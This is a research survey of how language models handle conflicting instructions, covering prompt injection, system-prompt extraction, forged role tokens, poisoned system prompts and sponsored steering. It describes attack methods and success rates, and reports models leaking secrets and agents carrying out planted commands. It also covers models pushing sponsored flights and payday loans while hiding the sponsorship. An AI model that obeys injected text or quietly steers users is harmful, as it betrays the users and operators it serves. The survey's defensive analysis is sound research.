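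*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) examines where models first go wrong when instructions conflict. A model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which one prevails, and write an answer that follows that decision. Kariyappa and Suh read the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the first step that failed. Failures generally became more common when more harmless conversation separated the two conflicting instructions. In tests of formatting rules, Gemma and Qwen increasingly failed to identify the operator's rule as the conversation grew.

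In most of its safety test failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in its reasoning but then gave an answer that violated it. In one example of this, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode that included the code. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, but here any reader can see the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

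They also found that models can recognise conflicts between instructions but fail to act on them. In a small test, the system prompt required English and the last message asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system prompt in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. The information was still available to the model, which suggests that a separate check could catch some of these errors.

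Fixed tests like these make one attempt at each conflict, while a real user can keep trying. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) measured the effect of persistence in an audit called Nevan. The researchers put a random 16-character string in the system prompt of 363 models on OpenRouter, a commercial router, with an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the string through ordinary user messages and succeeded with 296 models, or 82%.

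This figure counts models, not attempts, and one success in any conversation was enough. The number of attempts also differed between models, so the figure isn't comparable with the pass rates above. For example, GPT 5.4 obeyed the system prompt in 98.3% of McCauley and colleagues' fixed tests, but Nevan's agent still got the string from it. An operator who wants to keep a secret needs the model to withhold it every time.

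The agent failed with 50 models, and the other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test. Those 50 include many of the newest closed models in the catalogue, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and all the GPT-6 models. About 2,700 further conversations with the models that remained late in the campaign produced only one more success. This is evidence of progress, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress that it shows only that their methods failed. The string also had no meaning, so a model that revealed it might have protected a password or a patient's record more carefully. The researchers advise operators to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules in software outside the model.

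### What probes find inside the model

A model that follows a planted instruction may have identified the source correctly but ignored the ranking, or it may have misidentified the source. The output looks the same in both cases. To distinguish them, Ye and colleagues examined the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. They trained a *probe*, here a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state which role the model has assigned to the token.

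The researchers trained the classifier on passages of web text that were not part of any conversation, wrapping each passage in each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical in all five copies, the classifier could tell them apart only by the tags' effect on the hidden states. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a classifier trained on them could learn to recognise the style and ignore the tag.

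They then applied it to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. When they removed all the tags, the figure was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The classifier was trained only on tags, but it responded to style even when the tags contradicted it, which means that the model's hidden states encode tags and style in much the same way.

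The result held for text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag, as commands planted in web pages usually do. Across 200 real conversations and four open-weight models, the classifier rated such text 76% to 88% user and at most 20% tool.

To connect this to attacks, the researchers had an agent summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. They varied only the text around the command and measured how strongly the model represented the command as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The measurement is taken before the model writes anything, so it could in principle serve as a warning. Their diagnostic attack, which imitates the style of a more trusted role, succeeded about 60% of the time across six models, four of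 them closed. Without it, the same models almost always resisted.

The rise from 2% to 70% does not by itself prove that role confusion causes the upload. The researchers changed the surrounding text rather than the hidden states directly, so the new text could have made the command more persuasive in some other way. However, the reading still predicted success among attempts that claimed the same role for the command. It is uncertain how much of the effect is due to role confusion, but some confusion is hard to deny because a tool tag changes the reading so little.

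The model also represented a token less as system text the further it was from the start of the input, and adding system tags did not change this. This may help explain why models in WhoWins followed the second of two conflicting lines in a system message only 10.8% to 36.2% of the time, though the two studies measured different things.

### Training models to respect the hierarchy

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on conversations in which instructions of different ranks conflict, so that they learn to follow the higher-ranked one. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that this training improved robustness in Wallace's experiments. The operator's better results on gpt-oss in WhoWins are consistent with this, though other differences between the model families could also explain them.

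A trained model may still memorise what attacks look like, which Ye and colleagues distinguish from perceiving where text comes from. Either kind of model would pass a benchmark of familiar attacks, but one that had only memorised them would fail on a new attack. The researchers think current defences rely mostly on memorisation, and cite adaptive tests in which attackers nearly always defeated models with excellent benchmark scores. Memorisation also makes a model refuse some of its own user's requests, for example when it treats every request to upload a file as suspect.

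Training can also teach models shortcuts that have little to do with roles. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work which found that fine-tuned models recognised roles partly by the type of task and by how close a passage was to the start of the text. A wrapper that adds a long preamble, or an unusual task, could remove the cue such a model depends on.

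### Reserved tokens

The markers between roles are usually *reserved tokens*, with their own entries in the model's vocabulary. If a tool result contains the text of a marker, the serving software can convert it into the reserved token or split it into ordinary text tokens. The text in the log would look the same either way, but the model would receive different tokens.

Zhan and colleagues used this to measure how much authority comes from the token itself. They put forged markers around planted instructions and changed only how the software encoded the markers, controlling for the extra tokens created by splitting a marker. They counted an attack as successful if the model called the attacker's tool in its next turn. On Llama 3.1 8B, in 400 cases with a harmful tool, the attack worked 97.8% of the time with reserved tokens and 39.7% with ordinary ones. Across two kinds of attack and three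 of the four model families, the difference was 39 to 66 percentage points.

Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a gap of 8.1 points for harmful tools and almost none for data theft. Turning off its reasoning widened the harmful-tool gap to 49.8 points, which suggests that with reasoning on, it detected the forged turn from its wording. In longer, multi-step tasks, the differences were smaller, at 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

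These findings seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, in which style overrode tags, but the two studies ran different tests on mostly different models. A forged marker sits directly beside the planted instruction and looks like the start of a new turn, whereas the role probes tested whether a genuine tag could control a whole passage that sounded like another role. For Qwen 3, the only model family in both studies, both found that the visible text mattered more. Most likely, models use several cues to identify a speaker, and the relative weight of those cues varies by family.

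Zhan and colleagues compared three pairs of models from before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all three pairs, tuning increased the preference for real markers. The markers appear during tuning only where a turn really begins, so the model can rely on them to identify turns. This reliance becomes a weakness when someone else can produce the markers.

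Serving software can block outside text from being turned into reserved tokens, and a common tokenizer library has an option for this. But in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the option misses markers used for tool calls and results. Fixing this would not end the attack, because on the four models tested, an attacker who tried substitute markers came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the success rate without the defence.

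### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

A more basic change is to mark each token's source in its embedding, where outside text cannot imitate the mark. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The first layer therefore receives a different embedding for the word "delete" when it comes from an email. The application's code decides which version to use, so no wording in the email can change it.

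The rotation adds no trainable parameters and can be applied to an existing model, which must then be fine-tuned to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples that included no attacks. The rotation raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 points compared with the same models using markers and a prompt to separate instructions from data, and usefulness changed little in most cases.

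Attack success rates fell too, though less evenly. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another from 45.6% to 28.1%. For attacks typed directly by users, it fell by about nine points on two benchmarks, by 2.7 points on a third and not at all on the fourth. Some models got worse on some tests. With Llama 2 7B, for example, the rate on one set of hidden instructions rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

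To test whether the rotation was protecting the model, the researchers gave planted requests the embeddings meant for instructions and left everything else unchanged. The model then carried out nearly twice as many of them, so the protection came from the rotation and not just from the extra training.

*Instructional Segment Embedding*, an earlier method, adds a learned vector to each token's embedding according to the token's role. In Zverev and colleagues' comparison, it did not consistently improve separation, and its average attack rates were close to those of the standard models. Both methods made instructions and data perfectly distinguishable at the first layer, but with the earlier method the distinction faded in later layers to about the level of a standard model, which may explain these results. Zverev and colleagues developed the rival method, and the original team might have chosen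 settings that suited the earlier one better.

Separate embeddings also require someone to decide in advance which text is data. This is easy for an email summariser, but harder for an assistant that acts on its user's mail. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email whose sender asks when a product will be released. An assistant asked to summarise the email should only report the question, but one asked to answer new emails should reply to it. A fixed label cannot capture this difference, and Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which the roles were clear. Their method also cannot help if a wrapper labels hostile text as an instruction, or if an intermediary changes the label before the provider receives the request.

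### What open-weight results leave unknown about closed models

Nearly all the detailed explanations come from experiments on models whose weights are public. WhoWins, the role probes, the reserved-token experiments and the tests of separate embeddings all needed access to the weights or to the exact tokens the model received. The provider of a closed model may add its own instructions, remove forged markers, filter the request or mark the source of each token internally, and its customers would see none of this.

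The behavioural tests show that closed models can also confuse sources, since GPT-5.6-sol put users' remarks into edited text and Nevan's agent got the secret string from several closed models. The tests also suggest that newer closed models resist direct requests better, but they cannot show why. A closed model might score well because it represents roles more clearly, because it has seen similar attacks in training, or because a filter stopped the attack before the model read it. Each explanation predicts something different about a new attack, and outside researchers have few ways to tell which is correct.

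It is also unclear whether these findings hold for larger models. The role probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the embedding experiments stopped at 13 billion. Within WhoWins, larger models did not steadily give more weight to the operator's line, so there is no clear trend to extend to frontier models. A provider could settle much of this by running role probes on its own models and publishing the results without releasing the weights.

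## Experiments with instructions injected by outsiders

An outsider who wants to repurpose someone else's application can usually only add text to its model's input. Since 2022, researchers have tested attacks under this constraint and measured how often they succeed. The results vary with the model, the wording and the attacker's goal.

### From typed commands to planted text

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, attacked GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and put hostile text where a user's input would go. They tried to make the model print either a phrase of the attacker's choice (*goal hijacking*) or the application's own instructions (*prompt leaking*). On text-davinci-002, the newest version tested, hijacking with a hostile phrase worked in up to 58.6% of attempts and leaking in up to 23.6%.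 Small changes to the attack text had large effects. Hijacking worked 70.0% of the time when the phrase was harmless, and the least effective wording for leaking worked 2.9% of the time.

Hijacking succeeded less often against the other four versions of GPT-3, at rates of 13.8% to 30.5%, perhaps because they were worse at following instructions in general. OpenAI has since retired all five versions. They took a single block of text with no role tags, so these rates don't reliably predict how often hijacking would succeed against models with separate roles and training in the instruction hierarchy.

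Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an application's user could be the victim of prompt injection as well as the attacker. They built mock applications on text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 and tested two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. In one test, they hid instructions in a web page that was open beside Bing Chat. The chatbot began asking the user personal questions, learned the user's name and put it into a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. Bing Chat stopped the session when a user typed known jailbreak text, but it followed such text when it came from a web page.

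Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks could work but gave no success rates. Their attack on Copilot was much less effective in larger programs. Some newer models resist planted text far better, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in McCauley and colleagues' tests.

The HackAPrompt competition again tested text that users type themselves, but on a much larger scale. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models: text-davinci-003, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), and Google's FlanT5-XXL. Each of the ten challenges imitated an application, such as a translator, and entrants had to make it output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

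In the competition, 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts that people tried on the practice page worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 that they formally submitted. The rate for submissions was higher mostly because entrants could test prompts first and submit the ones that worked. The practice rate was 7% to 8% for every model, but this does not mean that the models were equally resistant, because entrants chose their own targets and successes against ChatGPT earned double points.

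The rules also influenced the attacks, and led one team to solve a problem that few real attackers have. An answer counted only if it contained nothing but the set phrase, but ChatGPT tended to keep writing. The team therefore padded its input until the model had room for only a few more tokens.

Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the prompts into 29 techniques. Their catalogue is useful but a weak guide to how common each technique is, because the counts come from GPT-4's labels for a sample of 1,000 prompts, and those labels matched the researchers' own only about 75% of the time. The researchers also warned that the prompts might not work on later versions of the same models, and at least 6,000 already worked only some of the time.

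*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition, against agents that read planted text. Entrants produced more than 8,000 successful attacks, including at least one against each of the 13 models, according to *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Competitors can keep revising an attack until it works, so these totals do not measure how a model would handle a fixed set of attacks.

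### What each family exploits

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) compared several published techniques on the same tasks. To see how the techniques differ, suppose a shop's wrapper asks a model to label each customer review as positive or negative, and one reviewer wants the model to translate a word into French instead.

The reviewer can add the request to the end of the review. This works because the model may carry out a request wherever it appears in its input. Some attackers put line breaks or other special characters before the request to make it look separate from the review.

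An attacker can also write that the earlier instructions no longer apply. Real users change their minds mid-conversation, so a useful model has to accept some changes of plan. The attacker passes off a stranger's request as one of these changes.

The reviewer can also make the task look finished by writing a fake answer to the shop's question before making the request. This exploits how a model continues text, since in most conversations a new request follows a finished answer.

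Attackers can go further by imitating another role. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes adding invented turns of conversation, so that the model treats the first task as finished and acts on what follows. This worked better than earlier techniques on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured probably explains much of its success.

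An attacker can hide instructions in outside text that the application retrieves. The attacker doesn't need an account with the application, only a way to place text where the application will read it. The instructions can use any of the wordings above, and they can be invisible to people, like the white-on-white text in a résumé that Liu and colleagues describe.

### A formula for injection and a way to score it

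Liu and colleagues describe all these attacks in the same terms. The application's task consists of a target instruction s_t and target data x_t. Normally the model f receives the two joined together and returns f(s_t + x_t). The attacker has another task, with an injected instruction s_e and injected data x_e, and uses some method A to work both into the data:

x′ = A(x_t, s_e, x_e)

The application then returns f(s_t + x′), and the attack succeeds if this response completes the injected task instead of the target task.

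In the shop example, s_t is the instruction to label a review, and x_t is a review praising a kettle. The injected instruction s_e is to translate into French, and x_e is the word "kettle". Without an attack, the model returns "positive". If it returns "bouilloire", the reviewer has used the shop's labelling software as a translator. The techniques differ only in A.

The attacker in this account is weaker than one who uses adversarial reprogramming. They control the data but not the instruction, and cannot change how the application handles the output. In the experiments, they also did not know the instruction or which model the application used.

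Two numbers measure an attack's success. The *attack success value* is the model's average score on the injected task while under attack. The *matching rate* compares its responses under attack with those it gives when it receives the injected task on its own. Suppose a reviewer plants 100 requests, each to translate a different word into French, and the model would translate 90 of the words correctly if asked directly. If it carries out 70 of the requests, giving its usual answers, and 63 of those translations are right, the attack success value is 0.63 and the matching rate is 0.70. The matching rate is higher because it does not count the model's own translation mistakes against the attacker.

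On harder tasks, a low score under attack may reflect the task's difficulty rather than partial resistance. When the injected task was to summarise a text, GPT-4 scored about 0.40 under attack, but it scored only 0.41 when it received the same task directly, and the matching rate was about 0.8.

The researchers used seven tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, and paired every target task with every injected task, for 49 pairs. On GPT-4, adding only an instruction gave an average attack success value of 0.62. False completion, the best single technique, reached 0.70, and a combination of techniques reached 0.75. Most of the attacks' success therefore required no special wording, even though the application's instruction was in the system role and the attacker's text was in the user role.

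Across ten models, larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to the combined attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success value. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. This explanation would also fit the GPT-3 results, but the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of size because OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4.

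### The same techniques on longer documents

Three years later, several of the same researchers used these techniques in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) to plant instructions in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The models had to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé, summarise an email thread or review a code change. The attacker wanted a high rating for the paper, a place on the shortlist, a link in the email summary or approval for the code. The team also added a new technique, in which the attacker poses as someone with authority over the decision, such as a hiring manager or a conference organiser.

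The table shows GPT-4's results from 2023 beside some of GPT-4.1's. The GPT-4 column gives attack success values, while the other columns give attack success rates. Each rate is the share of 100 documents in which the attacker got the desired outcome. The numbers are therefore comparable only within a column.

| Technique | GPT-4, short texts | GPT-4.1, résumés | GPT-4.1, emails | GPT-4.1, code |
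|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| Added instruction | 0.62 | 18% | 0% | 30% |
| Special characters | 0.66 | 20% | 1% | 35% |
| Earlier instructions cancelled | 0.65 | 27% | 2% | 40% |
| False completion | 0.70 | 19% | 0% | 34% |
| Combination | 0.75 | 29% | 2% | 41% |
| False authority | – | 98% | 68% | 86% |

GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes without an attack and 30% with an added instruction. With only 100 documents, sampling error alone could account for this gap, so it is hardly evidence that the instruction had an effect.

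The older techniques almost never got a link into GPT-4.1's email summaries, but false authority did so in 68% of cases. False authority may work better because it gives the model an apparent reason for the decision. A hiring manager's note would be relevant to a shortlist if it were real, whereas a demand to drop the task doesn't belong in any résumé. Training against familiar attacks could teach a model to ignore such demands without teaching it to check who wrote the note, though this experiment did not test that explanation.

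False authority still works on newer models. It succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack. Liu and colleagues report only this technique for GPT-5.6, so their results do not show whether the older techniques still work on it.

### Fixed attacks on browsing and coding agents

Researchers invented most of the attacks above, and real attackers may write differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*BrowseSafe++*, 2026) collected injections from pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote each page to protect privacy but left the injection unchanged, and made a matching page without it. Of the 38,675 pairs, 32,187 contain an injection from a live website, and the rest come from an earlier benchmark.

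When the researchers replayed these injections unchanged, the attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. This suggests that most injections now on the web pose little danger to a current agent on any one visit. But the low rates may be partly due to how the researchers found the pages. A classifier or a list of suspicious patterns first had to flag each page, and then three models had to largely agree that it contained an injection, so the collection probably omits attacks subtle enough to pass as ordinary text. When an automated attacker could revise each injection after a failure, the average success rate rose to 78.79%.

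Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. Kariyappa and Suh saw a similar gap when Gemma was given conflicting instructions.

Rates are higher in INFUSE, which tests agents that work by running commands on a computer. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a system, and 56 attacks that try to make the agent do something harmful, such as leaking a credential or creating an administrator account. The injected instructions are in files, file names, program output and other material the agent reads as it works. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, a judge model found that the attack had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in an average of 19.6% of runs. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file, gave a rate of 15.4%.

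Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut off many of its runs, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the result as robustness. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried it out along with the rest. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would usually have noticed nothing. This attack does not quite fit the 2023 definition, in which the injected task replaces the target task, because an agent can do both.

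The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. The researchers took 456 cases in which an attack had already worked and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model, task and attack. The attack worked again in only 102 cases (22.4%). An attack success rate measured in one agent program therefore does not necessarily hold for another, even when both use the same model.

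### Redirecting, extracting and acting

An attacker may want to redirect an application to another task, extract its system prompt or trigger an action. To redirect the application, the attacker must get the model to produce an answer that the operator did not ask for. Someone who does this to a customer-service bot can read the answer in their own chat window. Extraction requires getting the model to repeat text it already has. In one HackAPrompt challenge, a two-token input made a model reveal its key, although its instructions forbade this.

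An attacker who plants text in a web page to extract a secret also needs a way to receive it, such as the link in Greshake and colleagues' test, because the application replies to the user. An injected instruction to take an action requires the application to have a suitable tool and permission to use it. The attacker may also want to hide the action, so the 2026 agent competition judged the agent's visible reply as well as its tool calls, checking for example whether the agent had concealed the injection from the user.

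Success rates for these goals can differ widely on the same model. Perez and Ribeiro's best rate for hijacking was more than twice their best rate for leaking. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a larger difference in a test of five models that write compliance documents. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's task never succeeded, and it leaked data in only 2% of trials, but attempts to falsify the document's content succeeded in 45%. For GPT-4o, the three rates were 30%, 40% and 100%.

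Claude Sonnet 5's rate averaged 10.7% across all five kinds of attack, the lowest of any model. A company that relies on the documents being accurate would find little reassurance in that average. If it had tested only whether outsiders could pull the model away from its task, it would have measured a rate of zero.

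## Experiments in which the wrapper's own instructions steer the answers

Any training the model has had to favour the operator's instructions helps an attacker who writes or alters the system prompt, whereas outsiders who plant text must overcome it. This attacker may be the operator, an intruder in the operator's software, or the author of a ready-made prompt that an operator copies in good faith. The model behaves as its provider intends when it gives the system prompt priority, and affected users normally cannot see that prompt. The attacker also controls part of the input map for every conversation, while a planted email affects only the conversations in which the model reads it.

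### Poisoned system prompts

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, give this attack a formal definition. Let s be the original system prompt, s′ the altered one and f the model's response. An attack is system prompt poisoning if there is an s′ and a non-empty set X of user prompts such that

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X.

This definition is very broad, since X can contain a single prompt and the new answer does not have to be worse than the old one. A shop that updates its system prompt to shorten its return window from 30 days to 14 would satisfy it. The formula also does not account for the randomness in an LLM's replies. The threat model is more specific, because its attacker wants worse or harmful answers, such as a phishing link in reply to a request for a dentist.

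According to Guo and Cai, attackers can reach the system prompt by breaking into the application, compromising a software library it uses, or intercepting its traffic. They can also publish an application that already contains the poisoned prompt. A dishonest router operator would need none of these methods, because the router already handles the system prompt in plain text.

The researchers tried three kinds of poisoned text on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The models had to rate the emotion in a sentence, detect spam, find vulnerabilities in code, judge logical arguments and compare decimal numbers. The researchers graded each attack as highly, partly or not effective. These grades show which attacks worked, but not how much accuracy the models lost.

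Direct orders to skew the results worked on every model and task. For example, when the system prompt stated that the code had no vulnerabilities, models missed flaws they had found before. Incorrect worked examples mainly affected inputs that resembled them, but they affected a wider range of inputs in long conversations.

The third kind of text contained examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. In the decimal task, the examples treated the digits after the point as whole numbers, which could lead a model to output that 7.18 is larger than 7.8. The examples usually misled GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Large reasoning models sometimes detected the contradiction and hesitated, while the smaller DeepSeek-R1 often failed to follow the faulty example.

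Users could do little to counteract the wrapper's instructions. On DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to reason step by step did not help, and in the decimal task only users who already knew the correct steps and spelled them out got the right answer.

### Prompts that fail only on chosen questions

*PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) studied poisoned system prompts that change the answers to only a few questions, which makes them harder to notice than a spam filter that approves every message. In its threat model, the attacker uploads a system prompt to a public marketplace, perhaps presented as a history tutor. A user downloads it and asks many ordinary questions, and occasionally one that the attacker has chosen. The attacker can query the target model but has no access to its weights.

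The attacker wants the model to answer the chosen question wrongly, however the user words it, and to answer all other questions as well as before. The prompt must also read fluently and not resemble the chosen question, so that a person or filter checking it finds nothing odd.

Pham and Le tested this with trivia questions that each model had originally answered correctly. They measured the effect on new wordings of the chosen questions and on 1,000 other questions. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. A successful attack produces a low score on the chosen questions without changing the score on the others.

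| Model | Chosen questions, ordinary prompt | Chosen questions, poisoned prompt | Other questions, ordinary prompt | Other questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |

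The attack lowered scores on the chosen questions by 20.6 to 71.9 points. On five of the six models, it also lowered scores on other questions by 6.4 to 18.2 points, which is more than the "minimal degradation" that Pham and Le describe. A user might still not notice, since few people run the same questions through a second prompt to compare.

In another experiment, the attacker wanted a particular false answer to a question on a subject such as health, politics or history. Pham and Le built the prompts using questions with two options, then asked them in open-ended form. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers scored 84.0 for agreement with the attacker's answer, and GPT-4o mini's scored 52.5. These figures are rough because each of these models answered only ten chosen questions.

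All six models are several generations behind current ones. Newer models might detect more false claims in a system prompt, but they might also follow a poisoned prompt more precisely. Among Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones kept more of their ordinary accuracy under attack, which Pham and Le attribute to larger models following instructions better. All the tests used single questions, so they do not show what happens over a long conversation.

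### Sponsored recommendations

An operator who wants to steer users can ask the model to do it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged, but did not order, the model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at about half the price.

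Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

To separate these influences, the researchers fitted an equation for the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

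P = σ( α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s )

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, while β and γ measure how much it responds to the customer's extra cost and the company's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the middle term is −0.1β for a customer with $7,000 and −0.01β for one with $70,000, so the same price difference counts ten times as much for the poorer customer.

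Most models responded to the customer's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. An operator's mild encouragement therefore had a large effect even when the amount the operator would earn had little influence on the model.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the customer and whether the model reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. On average, 65% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price.

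The results were worse when the product itself was harmful. In one test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of replies. The other nine models did so at least 60% of the time, although the condition about the user's benefit gave them a reason not to.

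### A replication and a request that users can make

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models and on two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The customer's wealth again mattered far more than the commission. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's funds from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by at least 78 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by only a few points.

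The replication also showed how much the figures depend on which model judges the replies. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The judges disagreed even more about concealed sponsorship, which GPT-4o found in 33% of replies and gpt-oss-120b in 5%. The tendency to recommend sponsored flights is well supported, but the exact rates are uncertain, especially for concealment.

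Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the customer's message, of at most thirty tokens, and left the operator's instructions in place.

| Customer's added request | Sponsored choices, ten open-weight models | Sponsored choices, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
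| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone produced most of the effect, so the table may have added little. A customer who cares about more than price would need a different request, and the experiment does not show how well one would work.

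The request to ignore the operator's instructions was least effective on gpt-oss-120b, which still chose the sponsored flight 13% of the time. Maier and colleagues link this to the instruction hierarchy. A request for the cheapest flight reduced the same model's rate to zero. The model can follow that request without disobeying the operator, who had only encouraged sponsored choices.

Changing GPT-4o's system prompt to tell the model to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored choices from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table reduced them to zero.

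Payday loans may be an exception. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that comparison requests would not protect people in financial distress, who cannot shop around, and that safety training is the only remaining control. But they tested the requests only on flights, so they did not measure whether this holds for loans. They also counted promotions by keyword, so a reply warning against payday loans would count as promoting them. From a check of 30 replies, they estimated this error at under 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish such a low rate.

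### What providers forbid operators to do

Providers allow operators to promote their own products, so a sponsored recommendation is not necessarily an abuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy in the specification has an authority level. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, developers can override most of these policies, but only within limits set by platform-level rules. By default, models should be objective and avoid steering users to serve an agenda.

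Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* summarises the rules for developers in an earlier version of the spec. Developers could give a model a specialised role or content preferences, but could not have it pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. For example, an airline's own assistant could openly recommend that airline, but a comparison site that claimed to be impartial could not secretly favour its sponsors. OpenAI could restrict or revoke API access for developers who broke its policies. OpenAI's summary of the August 2026 revision mentions no change to these limits.

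The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests the company has since developed to measure how well models follow the specification.

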